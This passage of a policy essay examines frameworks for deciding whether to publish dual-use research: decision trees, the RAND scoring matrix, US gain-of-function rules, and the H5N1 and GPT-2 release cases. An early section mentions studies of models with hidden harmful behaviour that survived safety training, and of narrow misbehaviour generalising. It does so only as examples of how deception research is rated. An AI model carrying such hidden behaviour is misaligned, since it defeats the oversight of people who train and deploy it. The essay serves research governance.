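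The argument is strong for containment, since a leak does the same damage whatever the laboratory intended, but weaker for publication, where the danger depends partly on what readers could already do. A dishonest lobbyist with access to a good language model could ask for misleading amendments without reading Dogra's paper. None of the five dimensions measures how much the paper adds to that lobbyist's abilities. Capability is also less fixed in software than in a virus. Starace's team acknowledges that a level 2 mechanism could deserve level 3 once other systems make it easier to reuse, and that the scheme doesn't specify which changes should trigger a new rating.

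The ratings also end up depending on purpose. Level 1 includes deception that "serves a beneficial purpose", and one argument for rating Betley's study level 3 is that its deceptive mechanism has no benefit in any context. But the study did have a benefit, because it warned developers that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general.

Level 3 could be particularly hard for defensive research to meet. Another of the eight cases is a study by Hubinger and colleagues of models with hidden harmful behaviour that standard safety training failed to remove. At level 3, a team must develop and test countermeasures alongside the deception. Starace's team concedes that this requires researchers to solve a problem that the field doesn't yet know how to solve. An institution that applied the rule strictly might hold back the paper that made the problem known.

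### US policy on dangerous biology, 2024 to 2026

US rules for federally funded biology also work like a decision tree, but a laboratory that answers wrongly can lose its funding. The US government issued its policy on 6 May 2024, to take effect a year later. The policy sorted research into two categories. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* explains that a project fell into Category 1 if it used an agent or toxin on one list and the researcher could reasonably expect a result on a second list. The researcher then had to say so in the funding proposal, and the funding agency decided whether the project belonged in Category 1. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* says this work involves biosafety risks, meaning that it could cause harm through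 an accident as well as through misuse.

NIH had planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a new policy and suspended federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects stopped. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

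The US government's replacement policy of July 2026 dropped the list of agents and kept a test of outcomes and consequences. A project that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research can't receive federal money. A project that could only *potentially* lead to one of the seven outcomes, with the same kind of consequences for society, goes to review. The researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work out of the forbidden category. An independent national body then makes a recommendation to the funder, within 90 days if possible. In a declared emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, the policy provides for a faster review that should take no more than 30 days.

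A researcher who concludes that a project is harmless must confirm this in writing, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of these confirmations each year. This is a stronger check on mistaken "no" answers than the Quickscan's, which relies on an adviser noticing them.

The yes/no question of whether the consequences would be significant requires a good deal of judgement. According to a footnote, the reader should weigh the potential benefit for medical countermeasures against the harm to society. Two careful researchers could therefore agree about everything an experiment would do to a virus and still disagree about whether it falls under the ban.

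Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the start date. The policy sets no single start date, but it gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance for institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The July policy is therefore the relevant policy at the end of 2026, but some of the committees may not exist until the new year.

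### What a list leaves out

Suppose a laboratory makes a crop fungus resistant to every fungicide in use, and the fungus is not on the 2024 list of agents. Category 1 doesn't apply, because it requires both a listed agent and a listed outcome, and only the outcome is listed. Category 2 doesn't apply either, since the fungus can't cause a human pandemic. The laboratory could truthfully report that its work was in neither category. The 2026 definition does cover the experiment, because it includes any microorganism that can harm plants and mentions resistance to agriculturally useful treatments.

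The 2026 policy still lists seven outcomes, most of them from the 2004 report. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms, which does not come from that report. These are hypothetical life forms made from mirror images of natural biological molecules, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports scientists' concern that they could evade immune systems. A footnote can fill a gap in the list quickly, but only after someone has noticed the gap.

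DNA suppliers have the same problem with lists of genetic sequences. They have largely screened orders by checking how closely each one resembles known dangerous sequences, but AI models can now design working proteins that look quite different from natural ones. Chan and colleagues report that one model produced a fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known example. That protein is harmless, but a toxin redesigned to the same degree might pass a resemblance check. From 13 October 2026, a US standard requires suppliers to flag sequences based on what they do. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on applying the standard.

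Research can also escape the rules because of who funds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some US rules on pathogen research apply only to federally funded work. The 2026 ban is also a ban on federal funding, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) points to the policy's own statement that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

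Replacing a list with a general definition closes many of these gaps but makes the boundary less clear. A researcher can check in a minute whether a fungus is on a list, but needs a forecast to judge "significant negative societal consequences". Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to a news report summarised in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the review of borderline projects because no number of lists can cover everything biology might produce.

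Both views are plausible, because the same looseness that lets a reviewer catch an unforeseen danger also lets them stop a harmless project. The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that harmless projects do get stopped, but those suspensions happened under the 2025 order. How often the 2026 review will miss dangerous projects or stop harmless ones depends on criteria that the national body has not yet written.

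### The cheaper training method in a tree and on a scale

The hypothetical AI team that cut training costs tenfold has no exact answer to the first question of the SSVC tree, about the supplier, because its finding has no supplier who could issue a fix. The nearest answer is "uncooperative or unresponsive", which includes suppliers that no longer exist. The team would answer "none" for exploitation, as far as it knows, although a rival may be about to use the same method. It would answer "precedence" for public value added.

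The first and last answers both favour publication, but for reasons that apply to security notices and not to this paper. When a supplier has disappeared, a notice gives the software's users a chance to protect themselves, whereas most readers of a paper on cheaper training could do nothing to protect themselves from its misuse. The paper would also be the first public source. That makes a security notice more valuable to defenders, but it would mostly make this paper more valuable to anyone who wants to build a model cheaply. The team would therefore get advice meant for a different problem, even after answering each question as honestly as it could.

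Deception Research Levels fail the team in the opposite way. A training method deceives nobody, so it is out of scope, and the team gets no level and no safeguards. If the team scored the method anyway, it would get a 4 for scale, because cheaper training could affect a whole society, and arguably a 4 for reversibility, because nobody can recall the idea once it is public. Under the highest-dimension rule, either score would require the team to notify a regulator, commission an outside security audit and redact the critical details, all within nine days.

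The answer to the first question can therefore make the difference between no safeguards and the strictest set. That may be reasonable for a scheme that covers only deception, provided the team doesn't take "out of scope" to mean "safe". Somebody could write a similar scheme for training methods, but Chan and colleagues note that even for biological risks, developers and policymakers haven't agreed on which AI capabilities are the most dangerous.

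### When the needed question is missing

A decision tree is quick and consistent because its users don't have to decide how much weight to give each fact. A coordinator who dislikes a company can't hold it to a stricter standard without giving a false answer, and a colleague can check that answer against the evidence.

A decision tree ends in an instruction that looks equally definite whether or not the tree suited the case, so a missing question is hard to notice. By contrast, a researcher who still feels uneasy after filling in a checklist can raise the worry with whoever reads the form. When people decide case by case, some will overlook a danger that others spot, but everyone who relies on a tree with no question about that danger will miss it.

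Designers can reduce this risk by letting users leave the tree when no answer fits. The SSVC questions would be safer for unfamiliar discoveries if each included the answer "none of these" and sent those cases to a person. The US review of potentially dangerous projects serves a similar purpose, but it can take up to 90 days, which uses up much of the time that the earlier questions saved.

Designers can also add the missing questions. A tree for AI findings might start with whether a competent reader could rebuild the method from the headline result, then how soon others are likely to find it, and then who could prepare if warned. The invented team could answer the first question in a minute and the third after a few telephone calls, but it has only a rumour to base an answer to the second on.

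## Can benefit and harm be scored and weighed?

A scoring matrix requires more judgment than a decision tree, because the user has to estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper that RAND's Meselson Center released in October 2025, sets out a detailed scoring procedure. The RAND group wrote it to guide the center's own publication decisions and hopes other institutions will build on it. It covers only the spread of information, so a laboratory worried about a virus escaping needs other safeguards as well.

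### Two forms and 26 questions

The project leader completes the first form, which has ten questions, while writing the proposal. If the project may produce an information hazard, the leader also suggests ways to reduce the risk and explains how the team plans to release its results. A separate part of the form covers benefits, including any use of the information to counter the harm it could cause. The organisation's leadership reads the form with the draft proposal and decides whether the project can go ahead.

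The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team on every approved project completes it within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's halfway point, because a team often can't tell what hazards will emerge until the work is under way. The first six questions cover the hazard in more detail, and questions 2.7 to 2.10 cover likelihood. The last six cover what the RAND group calls consequence management, which includes export controls and how well anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the culprit.

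At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again. The leadership compares the new answers with the old ones and looks for unexpected hazards. In severe or unusual cases, the leadership can consult a review board of internal and external experts, but it still makes the decision.

### From scores to a restriction

The likelihood scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The directive assigns a probability range to each of seven phrases, so that "unlikely" means the same thing in every intelligence report. The RAND group merged the two lowest ranges into one and the two highest into another, which leaves five scores.

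| Score | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost no chance, or very unlikely | 1–20% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| 3 | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| 4 | Likely | 55–80% |
| 5 | Very likely, or almost certain | 80–99% |

The consequence scale runs from 1, for negligible impact, to 5, for catastrophic impact. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Score the four likelihood questions and four of the consequence questions (2.13 to 2.16) from 1 to 5.
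2. Average the likelihood scores and, separately, the consequence scores.
3. Convert each average into an "anchored" score.
4. Find the cell of the five-by-five matrix where the two anchored scores meet, and read off the risk category.
5. Look up the outcome and the restriction for that category.

| Risk category | Outcome: information disclosure risks | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Proceed, with no restriction |
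| Intermediate | Some | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as the methodology or sensitive datasets |
| High | Major | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Major | Do not conduct the research |

The high and critical categories share the label "major", which may be why the RAND group counts three categories in one chapter and four in its summary.

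The group's example scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, meaning the harm is about as likely as not but fairly small. This puts it in the intermediate category, so the team should publish without the methodology.

The matrix does not score benefits, so a study that might lead to a vaccine can end up in the same cell as one that would interest only a few specialists. If the leadership treats the two differently, it must do so for reasons outside the matrix.

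### What an average hides

Suppose a study's four consequence scores are 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, the same as if the study had scored 2 on every question. With a likelihood of 3, a study with either set of scores would get the recommendation in the RAND example. A highest-score rule, like the one in Deception Research Levels, would give the study with the first set a 5.

Averaging works well when several scores measure the same thing, because careless errors partly cancel out, but the RAND questions measure different things. If nobody could stop an attack, being able to trace it afterwards helps only a little.

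The scores are also ordinal, so they rank harms without showing how far apart they are. Suppose each step on the consequence scale meant ten times as many deaths, from 10 at a score of 1 to 100,000 at a score of 5. The four harms in the first study would then average about 25,000 deaths, which is between a 4 and a 5, but their average score of 2 would correspond to 100 deaths.

Averaging can also distort the likelihood score in the other direction, by making it too high. The RAND group treats likelihood as a combination of threats and vulnerabilities, roughly whether anyone wants to do harm and whether there is a weakness to exploit. Misuse requires both. If each has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the chance of misuse is 25%, which is a 2 on the scale. But a 50% chance is a 3, so averaging the two scores gives a 3.

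### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Each score in a matrix covers a range, and some of the ranges are very wide. The RAND group points out that probabilities of 0.01% and 1% fall into the same range. If misuse would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 100 at the first probability and 10,000 at the second. The lowest score extends to 20%, so a study with a 15% chance of the same disaster, or 150,000 expected deaths, would also get a 1. The group notes that severe but very unlikely events can end up in the intermediate category, where the team may publish everything except the hazardous details.

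*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such problems affect risk matrices in general. A typical matrix may be able to compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and unambiguously. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a consequence score of 3 covers 100 to 1,000 deaths. A study with a 46% chance of causing 110 deaths would get a likelihood score of 3 on the RAND scale, and one with a 44% chance of causing 900 deaths would get a 2. Both would get a 3 for consequence. The first study would be rated at least as dangerous as the second, although its expected death toll is only about an eighth as large.

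Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more likely harms are also the milder ones. Suppose, for example, that a two-by-two matrix counts a probability above 50% as high and a harm above 50, on a scale of 0 to 100, as severe. It rates a risk that exceeds only one of these thresholds as "medium" and a risk that exceeds neither as "low".

| Probability | Harm | Expected harm | Rating |
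|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

The largest of the three risks gets the lowest rating, so anyone who followed the matrix would do worse than someone who picked at random. According to a post on the blog Eight to Late (2009), this pattern is quite common, since many situations combine frequent small harms with rare large ones. Dual-use research probably fits the pattern too, because petty misuse is easier than mass murder. A five-by-five grid has finer steps, so it should produce fewer such errors, but the RAND grid has only one step for everything below 20%.

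Some errors come from poor design and are avoidable. An article in JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers its authors examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a more coherent kind of matrix for public warnings about hazards such as severe weather. It uses probabilistic forecasts and includes a method for checking how good the warnings were. Biosecurity reviewers would find this approach hard to copy because, unlike forecasters, who soon learn whether a storm arrived, they may never learn whether somebody misused a paper. They also see too few cases to tell a good scoring system from a bad one.

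Cox also objected that the scores depend on subjective judgement, which better design would not change. Two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and advised people to use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

The RAND group cites Cox and largely accepts the criticism. It advises readers to treat the matrix as "just one view of a study's risk". For unlikely but severe events, it recommends especially careful judgement, which may include calculating expected value directly and comparing the study with other dangers of this kind.

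This advice is sensible, but it makes the matrix of little use in the cases that matter most. The matrix is unnecessary if a team can defend a direct calculation, and the advice doesn't help teams that can't. The group also makes the risk category "the primary, but not only, consideration" in the final decision, which is a lot of weight to give one view among several.

If each score on a scale stood for a probability ten times higher than the last, 0.01% and 1% would get different scores. But the user would have to know which figure was closer to the truth.

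### Who knows how likely misuse is?

Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, argue that scientists generally can't know this. Under the 2012 US policy they were writing about, reviewers checked a project against a list of agents and a list of experiments, then against the definition of dual-use research of concern, and finally assessed its risks and benefits. Lev and Samimian-Darash consider the definition too vague to apply consistently and would skip that step, but they object mainly that the policy gave the assessment to scientists.

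Lev and Samimian-Darash think scientists are well placed to judge how likely and how large the public-health benefits are, how much damage misuse would do, and perhaps how much skill it would take. But scientists don't know whether any group wants to misuse the research, what that group is capable of, or how well the authorities are doing at stopping it. They have to guess, and underestimating the likelihood of misuse endangers the public, while overestimating it holds back valuable research. Lev and Samimian-Darash leave open whether reviewers should err on the side of caution.

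The security services have some of the missing information but are unlikely to share it widely. A small group of US scientists with security clearances received occasional briefings, but its scope and authority were too limited for this purpose. Officials could tell reviewers only whether the likelihood was high or low. Lev and Samimian-Darash expect scientists to reject this compromise because they would want to see the reasons before accepting limits on their work, and those reasons would be secret.

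The 2012 policy is no longer in force, but the objection also applies to the RAND forms. A project leader must answer the four likelihood questions in detail but may answer "I don't know" to the questions on consequence management. If Lev and Samimian-Darash are right, "I don't know" is often the only honest answer to the likelihood questions too. RAND employs security analysts who can help, but a university biologist may not have access to anyone with that expertise.

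Lev and Samimian-Darash may overestimate how much secret information could add. A paper stays available for decades, and its most dangerous reader may not have formed any plans yet. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, to a scientist in a government laboratory. An insider like that is hard to identify in advance. Intelligence would help most with known groups that are already looking for a weapon.

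### Starting from the scientific question

Imperiale and Casadevall, microbiologists who both served for nine years on the board that advises the US government on dual-use biology, doubt that anyone can reliably measure either benefit or harm. Their 2018 paper, *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, argues that nobody can measure the value of research at the time it is done, and that estimates of risk depend on assumptions that can produce very different answers. For experiments that make viruses more dangerous, some calculations suggest that a disastrous accident is likely in the near future, while others put the probability close to zero.

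Differences between risk estimates can easily reverse a decision. Suppose an experiment would certainly save 100 lives and an accident would kill a million people. The expected value is positive only if the chance of an accident is below one in 10,000. A reviewer who estimates one in 1,000 will reject the experiment, and one who estimates one in 100,000 will approve it, although both calculated correctly.

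Imperiale and Casadevall propose starting with the scientific question and letting its importance for medicine and science determine how much risk is acceptable. For instance, if public-health experts need to know whether a wild virus could spread among mammals, an experiment that gives the virus new abilities may be justified under safe conditions. Giving HIV a new way to spread would not be justified, because no important medical question depends on it.

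This approach has the advantage of starting with something scientists know about. It also makes the benefit a condition of doing the work, which the RAND matrix does not. A reviewer could use it to reject a pointless experiment without estimating any probability.

This approach is less helpful when the question is important, as it usually is in the hard cases. The reviewer must still decide whether the risk is acceptable, which requires the estimate that Imperiale and Casadevall consider unreliable. Judging importance is also a way of predicting value, so their first objection applies to their own proposal, though less strongly, because ranking questions is easier than estimating how many lives an answer will save. Even if a question is important, a particular experiment may not be needed, because a safer one might answer it. The approach also mainly addresses whether to do the work, while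 a researcher who already has a dangerous result needs to know what to publish.

### The cheaper training method on the grid

The hypothetical AI team that found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute could complete both RAND forms in an afternoon, well within its nine days. But it would first have to decide which harm to score. Somebody will almost certainly use cheaper training for spam or propaganda, which might deserve a 5 for likelihood and a 2 for consequence. A catastrophe involving a much more capable model might deserve a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for consequence. If the team averages the scores for the two harms, it gets 3 for likelihood and 3.5 for consequence, which describes neither harm.

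If the team scores only the catastrophe, the method may fall into the intermediate category, and the advice would be to publish without the methodology. That would achieve little, because the method is so easy to rebuild. The matrix rates how dangerous the information is, but the team needs to know how much of that danger it can prevent, which depends on the rival group. The team could mention the rival on the second form, where it describes how new and accessible the information is, but the matrix has no axis for this.

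### What the scores are still good for

Even unreliable scores leave a record. The RAND group suggests that institutions log the projects they assess, their decisions and their reasons, and consider publishing anonymised summaries. A reviewer could then check whether an institution treats similar projects alike.

Such a log would also make a review process easier for outsiders to judge. After the controversy over the H5N1 bird-flu experiments, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to discuss worrying papers submitted to its journals. Imperiale, in a National Academies publication, reports that the society has asked authors for changes but has not rejected any paper over biosafety or biosecurity. Either the papers were safe enough after revision or the committee was too lenient, and outsiders can't tell which from the number of rejections. A record of how dangerous the reviewers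 thought each paper was, before and after the changes, would give them something to examine.

Separate scores can also show why reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers both give a paper a 5 for consequence, but one gives it a 1 for likelihood and the other a 4. They agree about the damage but disagree about how likely anyone is to cause it, so they should consult someone who knows about possible attackers. If they had only called the paper "fairly safe" or "too dangerous", they might have spent the meeting arguing about the biology. The institution has to keep the individual scores, because an average would hide the disagreement.

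Reviewers may also give the same scores but want different outcomes. In another National Academies publication, Diggans describes the review of a report by Microsoft and the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience. The reviewers' opinions varied widely and reflected how much risk each would tolerate. The least tolerant reviewers can have an outsized influence in such a review because the authors remove information until everyone is satisfied. Diggans calls for a shared vocabulary and a structured framework in which reviewers would have to defend how they classify a hazard.

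Scores could supply part of that framework. A cautious reviewer who wanted to remove a paragraph would have to say whether it made misuse more likely or more harmful, and by how much. If that reviewer's scores matched everyone else's, the group would know that they disagreed about how much risk to accept. They could then settle that question openly instead of deleting paragraphs until the objections stopped.

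The RAND group hasn't shown that its own scores work this way. It tried its questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects, but doesn't report whether different people gave the same project similar scores or whether the scores changed what anyone published.

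## How were real discoveries handled, and did disclosure help attackers or defenders?

Publishing a dangerous finding can inform both people who would misuse it and people who could guard against the misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging which group gains more. The framework considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

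### What tips the balance

| Factor | Favours attackers when | Favours defenders when |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the knowledge without the paper | Attackers could not find it themselves or learn it from each other | Defenders could not find it themselves, or did not know there was a danger |
| Ability to use the paper | Attackers read research, and the paper contains nearly everything they need | Defenders can turn the knowledge into protection |
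| People looking for a solution | Few would start after reading the paper | Many would start |
| Existence of a solution | The weakness is fundamental, or the attack overwhelms any defence | A small change removes the weakness |
| Cost of spreading the solution | Many people must change their habits or replace equipment | One company can install the change for everybody |

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 100 groups would like to misuse a finding. Five could discover it on their own, and 80 couldn't use even a full description, so publishing the description changes what the remaining 15 can do. If the researchers also release code that half of the 80 can run, the number of groups affected rises to 55. Releasing trained weights extends the zone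 to groups that can't afford to train a model, while publishing a deep theoretical insight matters most to strong groups that nearly reached it themselves.

Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If four laboratories have the same result and each assumes another will publish it, all four will publish, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did.

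That is a good reason to want a common rule, but it is a weaker guide for a laboratory whose field has none. Under this advice, the hypothetical AI team with the cheaper training method should ignore the rumour about its rival and ask whether every laboratory should publish such savings immediately. If the answer is no and the rival publishes next week anyway, the team's restraint will have delayed the method's release by only a week. The framework is also inconsistent, because it counts what attackers could discover by themselves but not what they could read in someone else's paper.

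### Why software flaws are easier to disclose

Shevlane and Dafoe think that coordinated disclosure of software flaws often helps defenders, because developers can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme example, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

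AI research often resembles the locks more than the software. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can patch. Researchers who propose to "warn society" about synthetic text are likewise asking millions of people to put less trust in everything they read, including what is true.

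Automatic detection could help, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can use a detector to find out which of their outputs pass. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to detect from then on, unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for cloned voices would also have to monitor ordinary calls. When the defenders are large platforms such as Facebook, they may not need the paper, because they employ many AI researchers.

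From this, they tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is a risk, and more often than in computer security. They did not measure this, and their conclusion is about AI research in general. It applies poorly to AI findings about weaknesses that a few companies can repair, such as two of the five cases below.

### The Partnership on AI's advice

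The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, began working on publication rules in 2019. At a dinner it hosted with OpenAI, AI researchers played the review board of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish an invented breakthrough. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the players doubted a single organisation could keep a result from coming out. Holding it back might gain a few months or years, so a review board should decide how that time will be used. Several players added that news leaks can force a decision before an organisation is ready.

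Afterwards, an unscientific survey of 20 AI researchers found three camps. One favoured openness in almost all cases, another review before publication, and the third sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that any restrictions should be the same across the field.

The Partnership on AI later listed several ways to time a release:

- *Delayed release* waits until protective measures are in place.
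- *Staged release* puts out weaker versions first, so that the researchers can see how people use them.
- *Timed release* sets a public date in advance.
- *Evented release* waits for a trigger, such as another group coming close to the same result.
- *Periodic evaluation* sets a date for reconsidering the decision.

Researchers can also share the work only with vetted people, or let users query a model online without giving them a copy. The organisation suggests that researchers who fear losing credit publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the paper's text. The hash doesn't reveal the paper's contents, but researchers can later use it to prove that the paper existed when they published the hash.

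The main difficulty is knowing whom to warn. The maker of a program is easy to identify, but nobody is responsible for fixing people's inability to spot a fake video. The researcher could warn people who work on detection, but would have to check that they do, and asking around may reveal that the technology exists.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends reviewing projects earlier, praising researchers who point out risks in their own work, and having conferences judge dangerous papers in a separate process. It also recommends that researchers describe the additional ability their paper provides and cite other work for the field's general dangers. That would make many impact statements shorter and more useful, and it addresses the gap in Deception Research Levels, which don't measure what a paper adds.

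The advice lists options without rules for choosing among them, but it serves the invented team better than the forms and trees did. The team could publish a hash of its paper now and release the paper when the rival announces its own. This would protect its claim to the discovery and leave the idea unpublished if the rumour is false. Submitting to the conference would still be a problem. The organisation suggests including a note to the reviewers about a possible delay, but several strangers would then read the method.

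### H5N1 influenza, 2011–2012

In autumn 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review two papers that *Science* and *Nature* were preparing to publish. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

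The board had two written tools, a definition of dual-use research of concern and a list of points to consider before communicating such research. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) presents the list as a sequence of steps. Reviewers first ask what harm somebody could do with the information, how soon, and whether the public might misunderstand it. If the danger is so great that no benefit could outweigh it, the information should not be communicated. Otherwise they list the benefits, weigh them against the risks "using best professional judgment", and choose what to release, when and to whom. The procedure has no scores, and it prescribes a particular action only when no benefit could outweigh the danger.

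The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended this before. NIH stated at the time that the advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that both journals held the papers back. According to the NSABB report, the journals' editors would consider leaving out data only if flu researchers and health officials who needed the full results could still get them. The US government started looking for a secure way to provide that access.

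It hadn't found one when the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then both groups had revised their papers, and Fouchier's group had clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The board also saw unpublished data on the spread of H5N1 and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further corrections.

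The two sides disagreed partly about the virus. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that Fouchier's did, and that somebody could misuse it soon. They also disagreed about whether, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, defenders could use the knowledge. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help health officials who monitor flu in birds and people. The minority replied that those officials couldn't detect such a virus in time, and that watching for mutations from a laboratory might distract them from the ones that arise in nature.

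The board gave the opposite answer the second time, but it was reviewing different manuscripts with different evidence, and a procedure should take such changes into account. The more serious weakness was that its first answer depended on sharing the details with selected people, which nobody had a legal and practical way to do. In its later report, the board described only two options for distributing such research, open publication and tight restriction such as classification. It also acknowledged that its assessments came down to "informed but subjective judgments".

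The US health secretary and the head of NIH accepted the second recommendation in April. Collins noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's paper. Kawaoka's paper was published on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Those dates were about four and a half and six months after NIH announced the first recommendation on 20 December.

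On 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened, the US government issued its policy on dual-use research. Lev and Samimian-Darash write that the policy gave officials tools they had lacked during the dispute, including regular reviews of the research they fund and the power to end that funding. The board then drew up four signs that communication of H5N1 research might need to be restricted: the research makes a virus significantly more dangerous, the harm could happen soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. The board left open whether a study must show all four, and suggested that one could sometimes be decisive.

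### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. No outside body had to approve the release, so OpenAI itself decided to publish a paper and the smallest of four versions, and to withhold the others.

| Release | Size of the version (parameters) |
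|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

*Parameters* are the numbers a model learns in training. The larger versions wrote more convincingly. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the intervals between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and use what it learned from each version to decide about the next. Four research organisations studied the models in the meantime. OpenAI also drew up a legal agreement under which organisations could share models with each other.

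The partners' results were mixed on whether to release the model. In the August update, OpenAI cited an experiment in which 72% of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said such results made it more cautious. In November, OpenAI reported that readers rated the largest version 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest 6.72. The next largest was already public, so this small difference made the company more willing to release the largest. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

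Detection of machine-written text remained weak. OpenAI thought that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and its own was about 95% accurate. If a detector also misclassified 5% of human writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts, compared with 100 at 99.99% accuracy.

OpenAI never named a result that would stop the release, though it said in August that a partner's finding or malicious use could change its plans. By November other developers had released larger language models, which removed much of the reason to withhold this one, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The staged release was a useful trial but a weaker safeguard than it looked, because reviews between stages protect people only if a bad result would halt the next stage.

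By the final release of GPT-2, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse" and acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. There are at least three possible explanations: the delay may have prevented misuse, GPT-2 may not have been much use to propagandists, or OpenAI may have missed misuse that occurred. OpenAI's evidence ends in November 2019 and can't distinguish between them.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated the model. Two master's students at Brown University released their own version to show how easily an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month. That comparison supports a shorter delay only if a month is long enough to prepare a defence, and nobody had a complete defence against convincing synthetic text after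 nine months.

Other developers adopted the approach. Hugging Face held back some of its language models, and Grover's developers released it in stages. Oren Etzioni, whose institute helped to build Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Publicity adds to the risk when part of the danger is that people will get the idea.

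Staged release also requires a developer to keep control of the later stages. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on the company's servers and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

### A drug-discovery model, 2022

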